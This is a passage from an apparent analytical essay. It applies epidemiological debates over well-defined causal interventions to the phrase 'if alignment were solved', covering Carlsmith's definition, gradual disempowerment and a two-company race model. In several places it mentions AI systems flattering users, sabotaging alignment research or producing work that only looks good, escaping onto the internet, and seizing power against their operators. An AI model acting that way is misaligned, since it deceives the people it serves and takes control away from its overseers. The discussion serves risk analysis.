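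The same ambiguity can affect a variable that looks simple. Pearl discusses VanderWeele's doubt that a town's temperature has a definite effect, since changing it might also require changing the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of nearby towns. Pearl would hold all of those fixed, change the temperature and see what follows. But Janzing and Garrido Mejia ask how much today's temperature affects tomorrow's. Changing the temperature of a litre of air around the thermometer will make almost no difference tomorrow, while changing that of the whole region's air will make a large one. Anyone who imagines changing the temperature has to say which of the two they mean, even though the two usually agree and people who only record the weather can ignore the distinction.

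Sometimes arithmetic makes it impossible to change one thing and nothing else. The hours someone spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise takes an hour from something else. Even an ideal experiment couldn't separate the effect of the added exercise on health from the effect of the lost hour.

### When a summary variable is safe

Many summaries cause no trouble. Pressure is one, since the molecules in a tyre can move in countless different ways and produce the same pressure. These ways differ in almost everything except the force on the wall of the tyre, and for the bumpiness of the ride that force is what matters. This suggests a condition for when a summary variable is safe to use as a cause:

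Every way of setting the variable to a given value has the same effect on the outcome.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, give a formal version. Let i stand for a fully detailed state of the cause, such as all the pixels of an image, and let C(i) be the value of the summary in that state. The summary C is safe for an outcome Y if, for any two states with C(i₁) = C(i₂):

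P(Y | do(i₁)) = P(Y | do(i₂))

Chalupka and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population of 100 neurons that respond to images. If an image contains a horizontal bar, some of the neurons fire together in a pulse with probability 0.8, wherever the bar is and whatever else the image contains. "Contains a horizontal bar" is therefore a safe summary for predicting the pulse. "Contains a vertical bar" is unsafe, because the probability of a pulse is 0 if the vertical bar appears alone and 0.8 if there is also a horizontal bar. But it is a safe summary for predicting whether the neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm, because a vertical bar makes them do so with probability 0.8, with or without a horizontal bar.

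Whether a summary is safe thus depends on the outcome. Spirtes and Scheines also describe a version of their example in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with a risk of 10% at a low total, 30% at a medium one and 80% at a high one. In that version, total cholesterol is as good a cause of heart disease as pressure is of a bumpy ride. But people in their population can also get another disease that depends only on HDL, with a risk of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. Since HDL can be low or high when the total is medium, the risk of that disease could be either 20% or 90%.

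The Alignment Forum post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* adds that LDL and HDL are themselves summaries, since many arrangements of atoms give the same level of each. Nobody has to specify the atoms if their arrangement makes no difference to the disease. But according to the encyclopedia article that Pearl quotes, smaller LDL particles contribute more to heart disease, so even the level of LDL may not be a perfectly safe summary.

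A summary is unlikely to meet the condition exactly by chance. In the safe version of the cholesterol example, the two medium mixtures carry the same risk only because Spirtes and Scheines chose equal numbers. Chalupka and colleagues find that in almost all possible systems, no summary is safe if it is coarser than the grouping of states with identical effects. Where simpler causes work independently, as the two bars do, Chalupka and colleagues take this as a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms. Pressure has such a mechanism, because the wall of a tyre responds to force. People calculate total cholesterol by adding two quantities, and there is no particular reason to expect the heart to respond to the sum.

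A named cause of a risk may be like pressure or like total cholesterol. An analyst can check by imagining the cause set in each of the ways its name allows, with the side effects removed. If the risk is the same every time, the cause is like pressure, so Pearl's reply works and the analyst can try to subtract whatever the different methods added. If the risk still varies, the cause is like total cholesterol, and its effect has no single value until someone specifies the components. The two forecasters who put the risk without misalignment at 5% and 15% could start by asking whether they are imagining one kind of alignment reached by different routes, or different kinds of alignment.

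## How precise an intervention has to be

When a forecaster explains what she means by "alignment", a reader can keep asking for more detail, such as which companies have it, from what year, and who checks. The questions have to stop somewhere, and epidemiologists disagree about where. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce argue that under Hernán and Taubman's approach, the questions would never stop.

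### The regress objection

Hernán and Taubman treat an hour of strenuous exercise a day as definite enough to study and "not obese" as too vague. Vandenbroucke and colleagues call this a double standard, since an hour of exercise might be spent cycling or playing rugby. *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al.* (Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce, 2016) adds that an hour of exercise is no better specified than the difference between a BMI of 35 and one of 25, and may be less well specified.

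Suppose a researcher accepts this and narrows "exercise" to "running". She now has to know whether sprinters and middle-distance runners get the same benefit. If she narrows it to sprinting, she has to know whether 100 metres and 200 metres have the same effect. Vandenbroucke and colleagues say this never ends, so she can't ask her first question until she has answered infinitely many others. If all running does have the same effect, "running" was precise enough from the start, but she couldn't have known that beforehand.

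They also think precision can be a waste of time. High blood pressure can start in the kidneys, the heart or the blood vessels, and the drugs for it work in quite different ways. But lowering it generally helps patients whatever the cause and whichever drug they take, so a doctor who says "we need to get your blood pressure down" is being precise enough.

Hernán could accept the blood pressure example, since it hardly matters how the pressure is lowered. But we know this partly from trials of particular drugs. Doctors can now talk about lowering blood pressure without saying how because researchers first tested specific ways of doing it.

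One vague description can be vaguer than another, which weakens the charge of a double standard. In the earlier example of the two towns, 10% of obese people died within ten years, compared with 7% of dieters and 4% of people who exercised. Suppose the 4% is an average, and the rate ranges from 3.5% to 4.5% depending on the type of exercise, but only from 3.9% to 4.1% among runners.

| What replaces obesity | Death rate after the change | Attributed share |
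|---|---|---|
| Diet or any exercise | 3.5% to 7% | 30% to 65% |
| Any exercise | 3.5% to 4.5% | 55% to 65% |
| Running | 3.9% to 4.1% | 59% to 61% |

"Exercise" is still vague, but it narrows the range of answers from 35 percentage points to 10, and "running" narrows it to 2. For most purposes a mayor could stop there. But these numbers are invented, and real ones might not narrow the range as much. If boxers died at the same rate as dieters, "any exercise" would be as vague as "not obese". So the objection that nobody knows beforehand which details matter still holds, even if the charge of a double standard doesn't.

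### Does water kill?

In *Does water kill?*, Hernán (2016) explains how precisely he would specify an intervention before stopping. The title question has no answer as it stands, because exposure to water could mean being hit by a tsunami or sitting in a hot bath. "Does drinking fresh water kill?" is better, but someone who drinks many litres in an hour can die. "Does drinking a swig of fresh water kill?" specifies the amount but not what is in the water. Hernán's next version specifies a swig from the Broad Street pump, which spread cholera in London in 1854.

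One could specify the intervention further, though nobody thinks it matters which hand people hold the cup in. The date matters because the pump was not always contaminated. Medical care matters because cholera kills mainly by dehydration, and most patients survive if they get enough fluids. What people would drink instead also matters, because water from another pump might be just as dirty.

Hernán advises researchers to keep specifying the intervention "until no meaningful vagueness remains". In an earlier paper, which Vandenbroucke and colleagues quote, he wrote that a well-defined counterfactual needs "a widely shared consensus about the relevant interventions". Together these imply that a researcher can stop adding details when the experts agree that the missing ones make no important difference. She doesn't have to prove that the hand is irrelevant before she asks about the pump. If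 the experts are wrong, she can refine the question later.

This answers the charge of paralysis, but the researcher now relies on background knowledge and educated guesses to decide when to stop specifying the intervention. A traditional epidemiologist who estimates the effect of obesity also relies on these, so the two differ only in degree. That difference is still useful, as the table shows, but it can't support a rule that some causal questions are meaningful and others are not.

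Defenders of the approach mostly accept this. VanderWeele (2018), in the online appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, says they commonly hold that every counterfactual is somewhat vague and that people make it more precise by saying more about the imagined situation. He cites a 2000 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland, among others. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, quote advice to compromise, because there is less evidence about more precisely defined interventions. Many people in a large study exercise, but perhaps none runs exactly five kilometres every morning.

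Some philosophers deny that a claim needs a precise definition to be meaningful. People said true things about lightning long before anyone knew it was electrical. If causes are real features of the world, "the effect of obesity" might likewise refer to something that nobody can yet define. This is a good reply to the objection that "obesity shortens life" is meaningless, but it is less helpful for defending numerical claims. Daniel and colleagues distinguish the statement that an exposure causes a disease from the statement that it raises the risk by 20%, and say the second takes more care because readers must know what the exposure means. An attributed share is also a numerical claim. The reply also requires that the words refer to one thing. Lightning was one thing, but in the cholesterol example the risk at a medium total was either 10% or 80%, and no advance in science would turn those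 into one number.

### VanderWeele's definition

VanderWeele gives an exact account of what the refinement is supposed to achieve. He calls a hypothetical intervention that sets X to x well defined if, for every individual i in the population, there is a single value Yₓ(i) such that:

X = x + the state of the rest of the world + the laws of nature ⟹ Y = Yₓ(i)

The arrow means "entails". If chance plays a part, the left side has to entail one probability distribution for the outcome instead of one value. Many states of the world may be compatible with X = x. The researcher has to say which ones she means only if they lead to different results, and then only in enough detail to determine the outcome.

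By this definition, whether "running" is well defined depends on how bodies work, not on what anyone has discovered about them. The regress that worried Vandenbroucke and colleagues therefore prevents people from being sure that a question is well defined, but it doesn't make the question ill defined. A researcher can't directly check whether a question meets the definition, so in practice she still has to use something like Hernán's rule to decide when to stop.

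Taken literally, the definition is very strict. If taking a pill in the morning rather than the evening makes a difference to even one patient, then "take the pill" is ambiguous for the whole population. VanderWeele says that investigators often accept some ambiguity, and that how much they can tolerate depends on the context and the outcome. They can also reduce it by defining the outcome more coarsely. If two ways of taking a pill would leave a patient's systolic blood pressure at 121 or 124, "take the pill" is ambiguous when the outcome is the exact reading, but not when the outcome is whether the reading is above 130.

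Allowing a distribution also helps with details that nobody could list. A forecaster who imagines an AI treaty doesn't have to specify the weather on the day of the signing, even if a storm could conceivably delay a flight and affect the outcome. She can treat the weather as chance because everyone would give it about the same odds. But she does need to specify whether the treaty includes inspections, because people will otherwise assume different odds for that.

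The part about the rest of the world is the hardest to satisfy. We can imagine one genetic variant being different and everything else staying the same, but this is harder with a change in a whole society. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, a 2005 paper by Greenland, gives the political example of whether more or fewer people in Kosovo would have died in 1999 if Yugoslavia had never revoked the province's autonomy. The paper calls for "reasonably precise definitions" of the alternatives, but "never revoked" doesn't specify how the autonomy would have survived. The leaders in Belgrade might have decided against revoking it, or they might have lost power to people who disagreed with them, and the death rate in 1999 might have depended on which of these happened.

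### Specified and feasible

Much of the quarrel was about a different demand, that people must be able to carry out the intervention. Vandenbroucke and colleagues attribute this demand to what they call the "restricted potential outcomes approach". They object that "there is a difference between specifying and doing", and that what people can do changes over time. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before they had statins to lower it, and the drug's arrival didn't make it a cause. Nobody can yet remove a harmful BRCA1 mutation from a woman who has inherited it, but the mutation still causes cancer.

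Their opponents agreed with that sentence. VanderWeele, Hernán and two colleagues replied in a letter that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be feasible. Broadbent and colleagues welcomed this as the clearest statement of the point they had seen, but complained that nearly all the examples in the literature were feasible interventions. Daniel and colleagues also say that specificity is the ideal and that feasibility matters only when a study is meant to guide policy soon. They cite researchers who estimated how many intensive-care patients would have survived if nobody had caught an infection in hospital. No hospital can prevent every infection, but the estimate shows how much harm the infections do.

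Daniel and colleagues' comparison of BRCA1 with body weight shows the difference between specifying an intervention and being able to carry it out. We can imagine that a woman had not inherited the BRCA1 mutation while all her other genes and her surroundings stayed the same. That change is easy to specify, although no one could make it. Doctors can help an obese man lose weight, but "not obese" doesn't specify whether he loses it from his waist or his hips, and the two may affect his heart differently.

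VanderWeele concludes that human action is neither necessary nor sufficient for a well-defined intervention. He thinks people prefer examples of human action because it is easier to imagine a patient taking a different pill, with everything else unchanged, than different weather. He says only a minority insist on practical interventions, and cites the statistician Paul Holland. Dong reads Holland as requiring less, only that a cause be something an experimenter could assign "in principle". That would still exclude obesity as a cause, because it is a characteristic of a person and not something anyone does to them. Pearl and Woodward ask only that an intervention be conceivable.

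So almost everyone in the dispute rejects the demand for feasibility, and the remaining disagreement is narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests. Broadbent and colleagues say that Hernán and Taubman wrote as if obesity could not count as a cause without a well-defined intervention, whereas the later letter seemed only to restrict the method to causes that have one. Broadbent and colleagues think that obesity is a cause and that epidemiologists need other methods to study it, and they call this position close to the letter's.

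For AI too, an intervention can be feasible without being precise. Governments could sign "an international agreement on AI" next year, but that description leaves almost all of the agreement's terms unspecified.

### Clear enough for one outcome

Dong thinks there is no general rule for how much precision is enough. He considers an intervention on X well defined for a particular study if the effect of X on the outcome is sufficiently definite under ideal interventions, and if researchers can work out that effect, directly or indirectly, from the intervention they have with the resources available.

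Both conditions depend on the outcome, as in the cholesterol example. Even for a single outcome, it can matter which part of the effect people want to know. Dong supposes for the sake of argument that a student's sex has a definite effect on what they study at college. Researchers might be able to estimate the total effect, but they would struggle to estimate how much of it would remain without sexist expectations, because all their data come from a society that has them.

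The precision needed also depends on the purpose. A mayor who wants to save lives should ask about diets and exercise programmes, but someone who wants to predict a country's death rate over the next few decades may do better with obesity, which is easier to measure than everyone's habits and covers the effects of many of them at once. Dong accepts that this involves a trade-off, and that people needn't give up a broad variable if its ambiguity stays within reasonable limits. His example is biodiversity, which may have no definite effect on the stability of ecosystems in general but may have one among ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways.

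"If AI developers were not racing" may also be clear enough for one question and too vague for another. In most versions of this scenario, companies would probably spend longer testing a model before release, since a company with no rival close behind has less reason to hurry. But the likelihood of a catastrophe depends on who controls the technology and what they want from it, which the phrase doesn't specify. Someone with a good answer about testing can easily assume that the phrase is also clear enough for the question about catastrophe.

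### When experts disagree about the details

Hernán's rule relies on experts agreeing about which details matter, so it can fail when their theory is wrong. It works well for the Broad Street pump because modern experts know how cholera spreads. In 1854 the physician John Snow suspected the water, but most doctors thought cholera came from foul air. If those doctors had applied the rule, they would have agreed that the choice of pump was irrelevant and stopped refining the question too early.

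Experts on AI risk have no consensus on which details of an intervention matter. Suppose Maria and Tom both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and someone asks them what the risk would be if every developer kept to a treaty against racing. Maria thinks it makes no difference whether the treaty includes inspections. Tom thinks that without inspections, developers would stay suspicious of one another and cut corners in ways the treaty doesn't forbid.

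| | Risk with inspections | Attributed share | Risk without inspections | Attributed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 9% | 55% | 9% | 55% |
| Tom | 8% | 60% | 14% | 30% |

Maria thinks the question is already precise enough, but Tom disagrees and can't give a single answer. Hernán's rule doesn't specify whose judgment counts. They could try to settle whether inspections matter, but that may be harder than answering the original question, and it is the regress that Vandenbroucke and colleagues complained about.

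They can specify inspections without settling it. Maria gives the same figure either way, and Tom can then answer. This suggests a better rule for a disputed subject: a question should specify any detail that a well-informed person thinks would change the answer, even if most others disagree. Under this rule, Snow's objection would have been enough to add the pump to the question. The list of details may be long, but it is finite because someone has to name each one and give a reason for it. As the list grows, each version of the question becomes narrower and has fewer historical precedents to guide a forecaster.

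How precisely Maria and Tom need to specify the intervention depends on the claim. All the shares in the table are above 25%, so they can agree that racing accounts for at least a quarter of the risk without mentioning inspections. If the claim is that racing accounts for most of the risk, Tom agrees in one version and disagrees in the other, so they have to say which version they mean.

No rule can include a detail that nobody has thought of. In medicine, contradictory trials might reveal a missing detail. Nobody can run repeated trials of a world without an AI race, so forecasters have to treat their own disagreements as possible signs that a detail is missing. If two people with the same evidence give very different answers, they can describe the worlds they are picturing, and each can give an estimate for both worlds.

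Sometimes the disagreement is about what the word covers. In Dong's example, one expert thinks a concept consists of A, B and C, while another thinks it consists only of A and B. If C affects the outcome, they will disagree about the concept's effect even if they agree on each part's effect. Maria might count a world as free of racing once companies have stopped competing, while Tom thinks the armed forces have to stop too. More evidence wouldn't settle this, so they would do better to drop the word "racing" and ask about companies and armed forces separately.

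Dong warns that a precise substitute may no longer be what people cared about. He uses an example from the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi, who imagines a society with two racial groups that are alike in education, experience and everything else that affects wages. If one group still earned less, the cause could only be race. But in actual societies racial groups differ in many of these respects, which is part of why race is so hard to define, so the imagined society may not tell us much about real ones. Maria and Tom could likewise agree on a treaty that specifies every inspection, get a definite share from it, and then find that it leaves out the competition they were worried about.

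## What "if alignment were solved" could mean

The phrase "if alignment were solved" doesn't specify what the aligned systems are like, who uses them, what alignment costs, whether anyone can verify it, when it arrives or how people achieve it. Well-informed people think each detail affects the risk of a catastrophe, so by the rule suggested for Maria and Tom, a forecaster should specify them all. Even with only three options for what the systems are like, three for who uses them and two for each of the other details, the phrase has 144 versions (3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Many would carry about the same risk, but some would make us much safer and others would barely help.

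### Solving, handling and avoiding

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives a definition that settles some of these details. It concerns superintelligent agents, which are AI systems that make and carry out plans and are far better than any human expert at nearly every mental task. The definition combines two goals. The first is safety, which means avoiding a "loss of control" in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is access to the main benefits that superintelligent AI could bring, such as cures for diseases.

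Carlsmith counts any loss of control as a failure on the alignment problem. He then distinguishes three ways of not failing:

| | Have people built superintelligent agents? | Can people safely use the agents' main abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | Does not arise |
| Handling it | Yes | No |
| Solving it | Yes | Yes |

In 2025 Carlsmith wrote that humanity was avoiding the problem, though perhaps not for much longer. People who merely handle it might use their superintelligent agents only for mathematics, or only under extreme restrictions. They might still get the main benefits of superintelligence from other sources, such as AI tools that don't pursue plans of their own or computer emulations of human brains.

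"If we don't fail on alignment" covers more worlds than "if we solve alignment", because it includes worlds where nobody builds powerful AI. In those worlds, nobody can misuse such AI either.

One objection to including benefits in the definition is that it would attribute to misalignment harm caused by misuse or failed coordination. Suppose every superintelligent agent tries to help its user, but humanity never gets the benefits because governments can't cooperate, or because a dictator uses the agents to oppress people. Under this definition, alignment would remain unsolved even though the agents did everything their users asked.

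Carlsmith answers this by defining a solution in terms of "access", which requires only that some humans could get the benefits if they chose to. A totalitarian regime that uses its superintelligence badly may therefore still have solved the alignment problem. This definition handles misuse well, but coordination failures are harder to classify. Two hostile countries might each have agents that could cure cancer, but keep them all working on defence for fear of being conquered. They have access to the cure in one sense, but a reader has to decide how dangerous a choice can be and still count as available.

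### What aligned systems would do

An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants, so if the operator is a terrorist who wants a pathogen, the system tries to make one. A system that refuses gravely harmful orders would turn the terrorist down, but it might still help a president stay in office for life, depending on what its designers counted as gravely harmful. A system that shared most people's values might refuse the president too. It might also act without orders, for example by sabotaging another country's weapons, which would alarm many people who say they want aligned AI.

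Carlsmith imagines a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of his army. If the general invades a neighbouring country because the dictator wants it to, its behaviour isn't "rogue" by Carlsmith's definition. It would be rogue if it ignored the dictator's instructions or refused to give back control of the army. This is a sensible way to separate misalignment from misuse, but an invasion harms the people in the neighbouring country whether or not the general is rogue.

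The essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* asks whom AI systems should be aligned with. It considers individual users, shareholders, democratic majorities, AI developers, and an objective morality or "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer). These can conflict. The essay mentions an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered people too much, although many users had rated it highly. The update was fairly well aligned if alignment means pleasing users, but not if it means serving their long-term interests.

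A reader of the essay replies that "to whom" either isn't part of alignment or has to mean the best interests of everyone. He thinks anything less would still leave many AI systems working against one another. Requiring everyone's best interests is a defensible definition, but it makes "solved" mean far more than most technical research could achieve alone.

The definition can also change unnoticed in the middle of an argument. Someone might say that a company with a working alignment method is sure to use it, because a misaligned system could kill the company's staff along with everyone else. They might add that aligned AI would look after people who lose their jobs. But self-preservation only gives the company a reason to build systems that obey it, while the unemployed need systems or owners that care about them.

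Some people think an AI would be safe only with what Carlsmith calls "complete alignment", meaning that it fully shares the values we would endorse after ideal reflection. They expect a superintelligence to pursue its long-term goals so forcefully that nobody could correct it, and slightly wrong goals to produce a worthless future. Carlsmith doubts several steps of this argument. He thinks that limits on what AI systems are able to do, and rules such as "don't lie", can contribute to safety. So people with different theories about what superintelligence would do may picture different systems when they hear "solved".

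Carlsmith's definition doesn't require the systems to have good motives, as long as people can safely get good work out of them. He knows this departs from common usage, since alignment could then be "solved" in a world where the systems would kill their operators given a good opportunity, but never get one. That world is safe only while the restrictions hold, so a war or a careless administrator could be much more dangerous there than in a world where the systems have no wish to harm anyone.

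### Adoption, cost and proof

"If alignment were solved" could mean that a method for aligning AI exists only in a research paper, that the leading companies use it, or that everyone who builds a powerful system does. One developer is enough to satisfy Carlsmith's definition, but he stresses that a loss of control could still be imminent then. A rogue AI might already have escaped, reckless developers might have much more power than the careful one, or the careful developer's method might not keep up as the race continues.

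Even if misaligned systems would cause every AI catastrophe, solving alignment would not necessarily remove all the risk. If "solving" means that one company has a working method, other companies' systems can still be misaligned and cause the same catastrophes.

Whether other developers adopt a safety method depends partly on the extra time and money it requires, which researchers call the "alignment tax". Carlsmith describes a strict standard, "fully competitive safety", under which the tax is low enough for a careful developer to keep up with even extremely reckless ones, all the way to the most powerful AI anyone could build. His own definition requires only that the tax be low enough, given the actual competition, to avoid a loss of control.

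An alignment method that takes six months to apply might be good enough for a developer with a two-year lead but useless for one with a one-month lead. Whether alignment counts as solved can therefore depend on how close a developer's rivals are, as well as on the method. A forecaster who assumes that alignment is "solved well enough to be safe in practice" may unintentionally be assuming a less competitive race too.

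Developers could also have aligned systems without knowing it. Strong evidence that a system is aligned may take a lot of time and money to get, and perhaps always will. A careful company would keep testing its system, while a careless one might decide that its own seems fine and release it. The careless company would gain a lead whether or not its alignment method is reliable. Its release would turn out to be safe if the method always works, but would risk everyone's lives if the method works nine times in ten.

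Proof of alignment also matters between countries. Suppose two governments want their AI systems to enforce a treaty. America's system would have to inspect the code and training data of China's system, but China would refuse because it would suspect the American system of passing on what it found. Verifying the American system first could reassure China, but America would refuse that inspection for the same reason. The treaty could therefore fail even if both systems were perfectly aligned.

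### Timing and route

A solution may come too late if a rogue AI has already spread across the internet, and even a timely one might not last. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require people to know how to align every more powerful system that comes later, so they can solve the alignment problem and still lose control a few years afterwards. He thinks humans shouldn't try to work all of that out now, because safe superintelligent systems could help them do it better. If those systems reported that they couldn't safely build anything more powerful, humans working alone would hardly have done better.

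*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* goes further and argues that alignment is something people maintain, like a marriage or peace between countries. Parents don't finish raising a child by finding the right answer, and people and AI systems will both keep changing. The reader who defended the phrase replied that a system that was generally good at maintaining and renegotiating things could itself count as the solution. The disagreement may be mostly about wording. Forecasters have reason to give dates, because "every powerful system is aligned from 2030 to 2060" describes a different world from "every powerful system is aligned in 2030".

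Alignment might turn out to be easy, or researchers might find a method during a long international pause. AI systems might also do most of the research, which is one of the things Carlsmith hopes for from safe AI. These routes lead to different worlds. If alignment is easy, it is easy for everyone, including people who want obedient systems for terrible purposes. After a long pause, governments have practice in cooperating and may have institutions for inspecting AI projects.

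If AI systems solve alignment, developers have to trust powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy. One argument is that this would go either very well or very badly. Fairly well-aligned systems would help researchers align their successors better, and so on, while badly aligned systems might sabotage the research or produce work that only looks good. If this argument is right, moderate misalignment wouldn't last long, and a small improvement in the first systems could make an enormous difference or none at all. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that enough good work can finish alignment research. If the problem gets harder as the systems and their tasks become more complex, even millions of AI researchers might never catch up.

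### When the definition guarantees the answer

Suppose someone defines aligned AI as AI that leads to good outcomes for humanity. Any AI that causes a catastrophe is then misaligned, no matter who gave the orders or how faithfully it followed them. "If alignment were solved, AI would pose no risk of catastrophe" becomes true by definition, and misalignment accounts for all the risk regardless of what we discover about AI. A funder can't use this claim to estimate how much alignment researchers could achieve, because a treaty or a good election result might also count as "solving alignment".

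A less obvious form of the same mistake is to judge alignment by whether people end up with what they wanted. Suppose a man tells his AI adviser not to question his business plan, the adviser obeys, and he goes bankrupt. His bankruptcy doesn't prove that the adviser was misaligned. An aligned adviser would arguably have warned him, since he didn't want to go bankrupt, but he also didn't want to hear criticism, and the adviser could satisfy only one of these wishes.

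Politicians might use AI advisers in the same way. Hugo Chávez imposed price controls in Venezuela even though he could have consulted many economists about them. Designers could build systems that put people's considered wishes above their immediate ones, which might prevent many disasters. But the designers would then have to decide which wishes count, and the systems would go beyond intent alignment.

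Carlsmith's definition avoids most of this problem. In his earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, he counted alignment as solved only if people had avoided "a bad form of AI takeover", so readers had to judge what made a takeover bad. In the 2025 essay, he asks whether AI systems took power in ways their users and designers didn't intend. If humans freely hand over power and later regret it, the result can be terrible, but it isn't a loss of control in his sense.

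Even under his definition, nobody can have solved the problem if a loss of control has already happened, so "if alignment were solved" selects worlds that survived up to that point. They might have survived because of good alignment research, slow progress in AI or luck. A forecaster who compares these worlds with ours could attribute the effects of all three to alignment.

### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

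The effect of these choices is clearest in the argument about whether humanity could lose control of its future even with aligned AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that it could, without any AI system planning a takeover. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people as workers, customers and taxpayers. As AI takes over this work, the need disappears. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think.

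The paper also argues that trouble in one area makes the others harder to protect. Voters might try to use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Anyone who resists these pressures risks losing out to people who don't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to prevent this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he treats gradual disempowerment as the default result even if developers align AI to "a given user and developer".

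Kulveit and colleagues define alignment in a footnote as satisfying what humans want, and apply the word to societal systems as well as to AI. An economy can therefore be misaligned even if every AI system in it obeys its operator. Solving alignment for the whole of society would prevent gradual disempowerment by definition, so people can dispute only the narrower claim that aligning each AI system would not prevent it.

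Critics reply that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or leave some humans in power. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own land, shares and computers. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners, and aligned systems can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. AI may produce most films and books, but humans with money still choose which ones to pay for.

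The same reasoning applies to the state. Ordinary citizens could lose most of their influence, but presidents and the heads of AI companies would have truthful assistants to warn them if they were about to lose theirs. These leaders want to keep their power, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. One critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

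This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is less reassuring for people who aren't presidents or large shareholders. The two sides could agree that 99.9% of people would lose their influence and still disagree about whether "humanity" had lost its influence. So they have to specify the outcome as well as the intervention, as epidemiologists do when they choose whether to measure deaths or heart attacks.

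The strongest argument that total disempowerment could happen even if alignment were solved assumes that nobody uses the solution. Companies might know how to build truthful AI but sell systems that flatter people, because customers prefer them. Governments might want systems that justify whatever they do to compete with other countries. Eventually even the executives might believe their own advertising and have no truthful adviser left. But companies need systems to be truthful on questions where customers can check the answers, and that honesty may carry over to other questions. Employees would also have good reasons to keep an honest version for themselves. The story is consistent with "solved" meaning that people know how to build truthful AI, but not with it meaning that everyone has truthful AI.

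In an online exchange about the paper, one of its defenders said he wasn't sure what the other side meant by "alignment is solved" and offered two readings. On one, developers can easily make any system intent-aligned. Such a system might still tell its operators that it could build a successor that would help them beat their rivals but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. The operators might agree, and an honest, obedient system could then build a misaligned one. If they took this gamble seven times, with independent odds, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

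His other reading was that AI systems play a nearly perfect game of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this mathematical model, an AI system and a person both pursue the person's goals, but only the person knows those goals, so the system has to learn them from the person's behavior. A system that did this almost perfectly would presumably think hard before recommending an action with a 10% chance of disaster. But he expected limited computing power to keep real systems short of this ideal, leaving plenty of room for mistakes. He was most interested in a third case, in which alignment is imperfect and people can gain an advantage by accepting less safety.

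### Two companies

The same exchange produced a simple model. Two companies, A and B, both start with humans in charge. A's humans ask their AI to make the company as powerful as possible by the end of the week. B's humans ask for the same thing, but insist on staying in charge. The more powerful company survives. If staying in charge makes B any less powerful, A survives, and its humans no longer run it.

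The critic answered that if alignment is solved, keeping humans in charge need not put B at much of a disadvantage. B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and leave the humans to decide later what to do with it. Apart from that, it only has to keep them alive, which would be cheap in a rich economy. He then supposed that B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three months, and that the company that finishes first takes everything. If alignment is solved and adds no delay, B wins about half the time.

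If alignment isn't solved, B spends an extra month on it, with a 1/2 chance of success. B now finishes first only if it began more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of both winning and keeping humans in control is 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6. In general, if the work takes d months, up to three, and succeeds with probability q, the chance is:

q × (3 − d) ÷ 6

This formula also covers cases between "solved" and "not solved":

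| Time B spends on alignment | Chance that it works | Chance that B wins with humans in control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1/2 |
| 1 month | 100% | 1/3 |
| 2 months | 100% | 1/6 |
| 1 month | 50% | 1/6 |

A perfectly reliable method that takes two months is no better for B than an unreliable one that takes one month. B's chance in a solved world could be 1/6 if "solved" means only that a reliable method exists, but it is 1/2 if "solved" also means that the method takes no time. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether solving alignment would save B.

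They could also agree on the meaning of "solved" and disagree about the facts. The critic thought that B would have to spend time on alignment only once, because its systems would then align their successors, while his opponent expected B to spend that time on every generation. If each new generation of AI delays B by another month, a two-month lead is gone after two generations. They might also disagree about whether the winner takes everything. If both companies can survive, B may lose some customers by being a month behind but stay in business.

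Another factual question is how much human involvement slows a company down. Suppose a human worker costs $5,000 a month and an automated one costs $1,000. For $10,000 a company can hire one person and five automated workers, or ten automated workers. If each automated worker is as productive as the person, investors will prefer the company that hires no people. This is a good argument that humans would lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that they would lose ownership of their companies, because an owner who leaves all the work to AI and collects the profits hardly slows the company down.

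The critic added that if B loses because it stopped to align its systems, the loss comes from misalignment and from A's indifference to it, so "gradual disempowerment" is the wrong name. That seems fair for B's case. But it also means that B would not lose if alignment took no time or effort, or if A waited, so the loss can be attributed to both misalignment and racing.

### An ideal intervention on misalignment

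Lady Nature, the imaginary experimenter who changed body fat without changing anyone's diet, could perhaps remove misalignment without any treaty, delay or research programme. Whenever anyone, human or machine, finishes training an AI model, she adjusts the numbers inside it so that the model tries to do what its operator wants. She doesn't change its skills, price or release date, and she doesn't tell anyone. No engineer could do this today, but a model's behaviour depends on those numbers, and it's reasonable to think that different numbers could produce similar skills with different aims.

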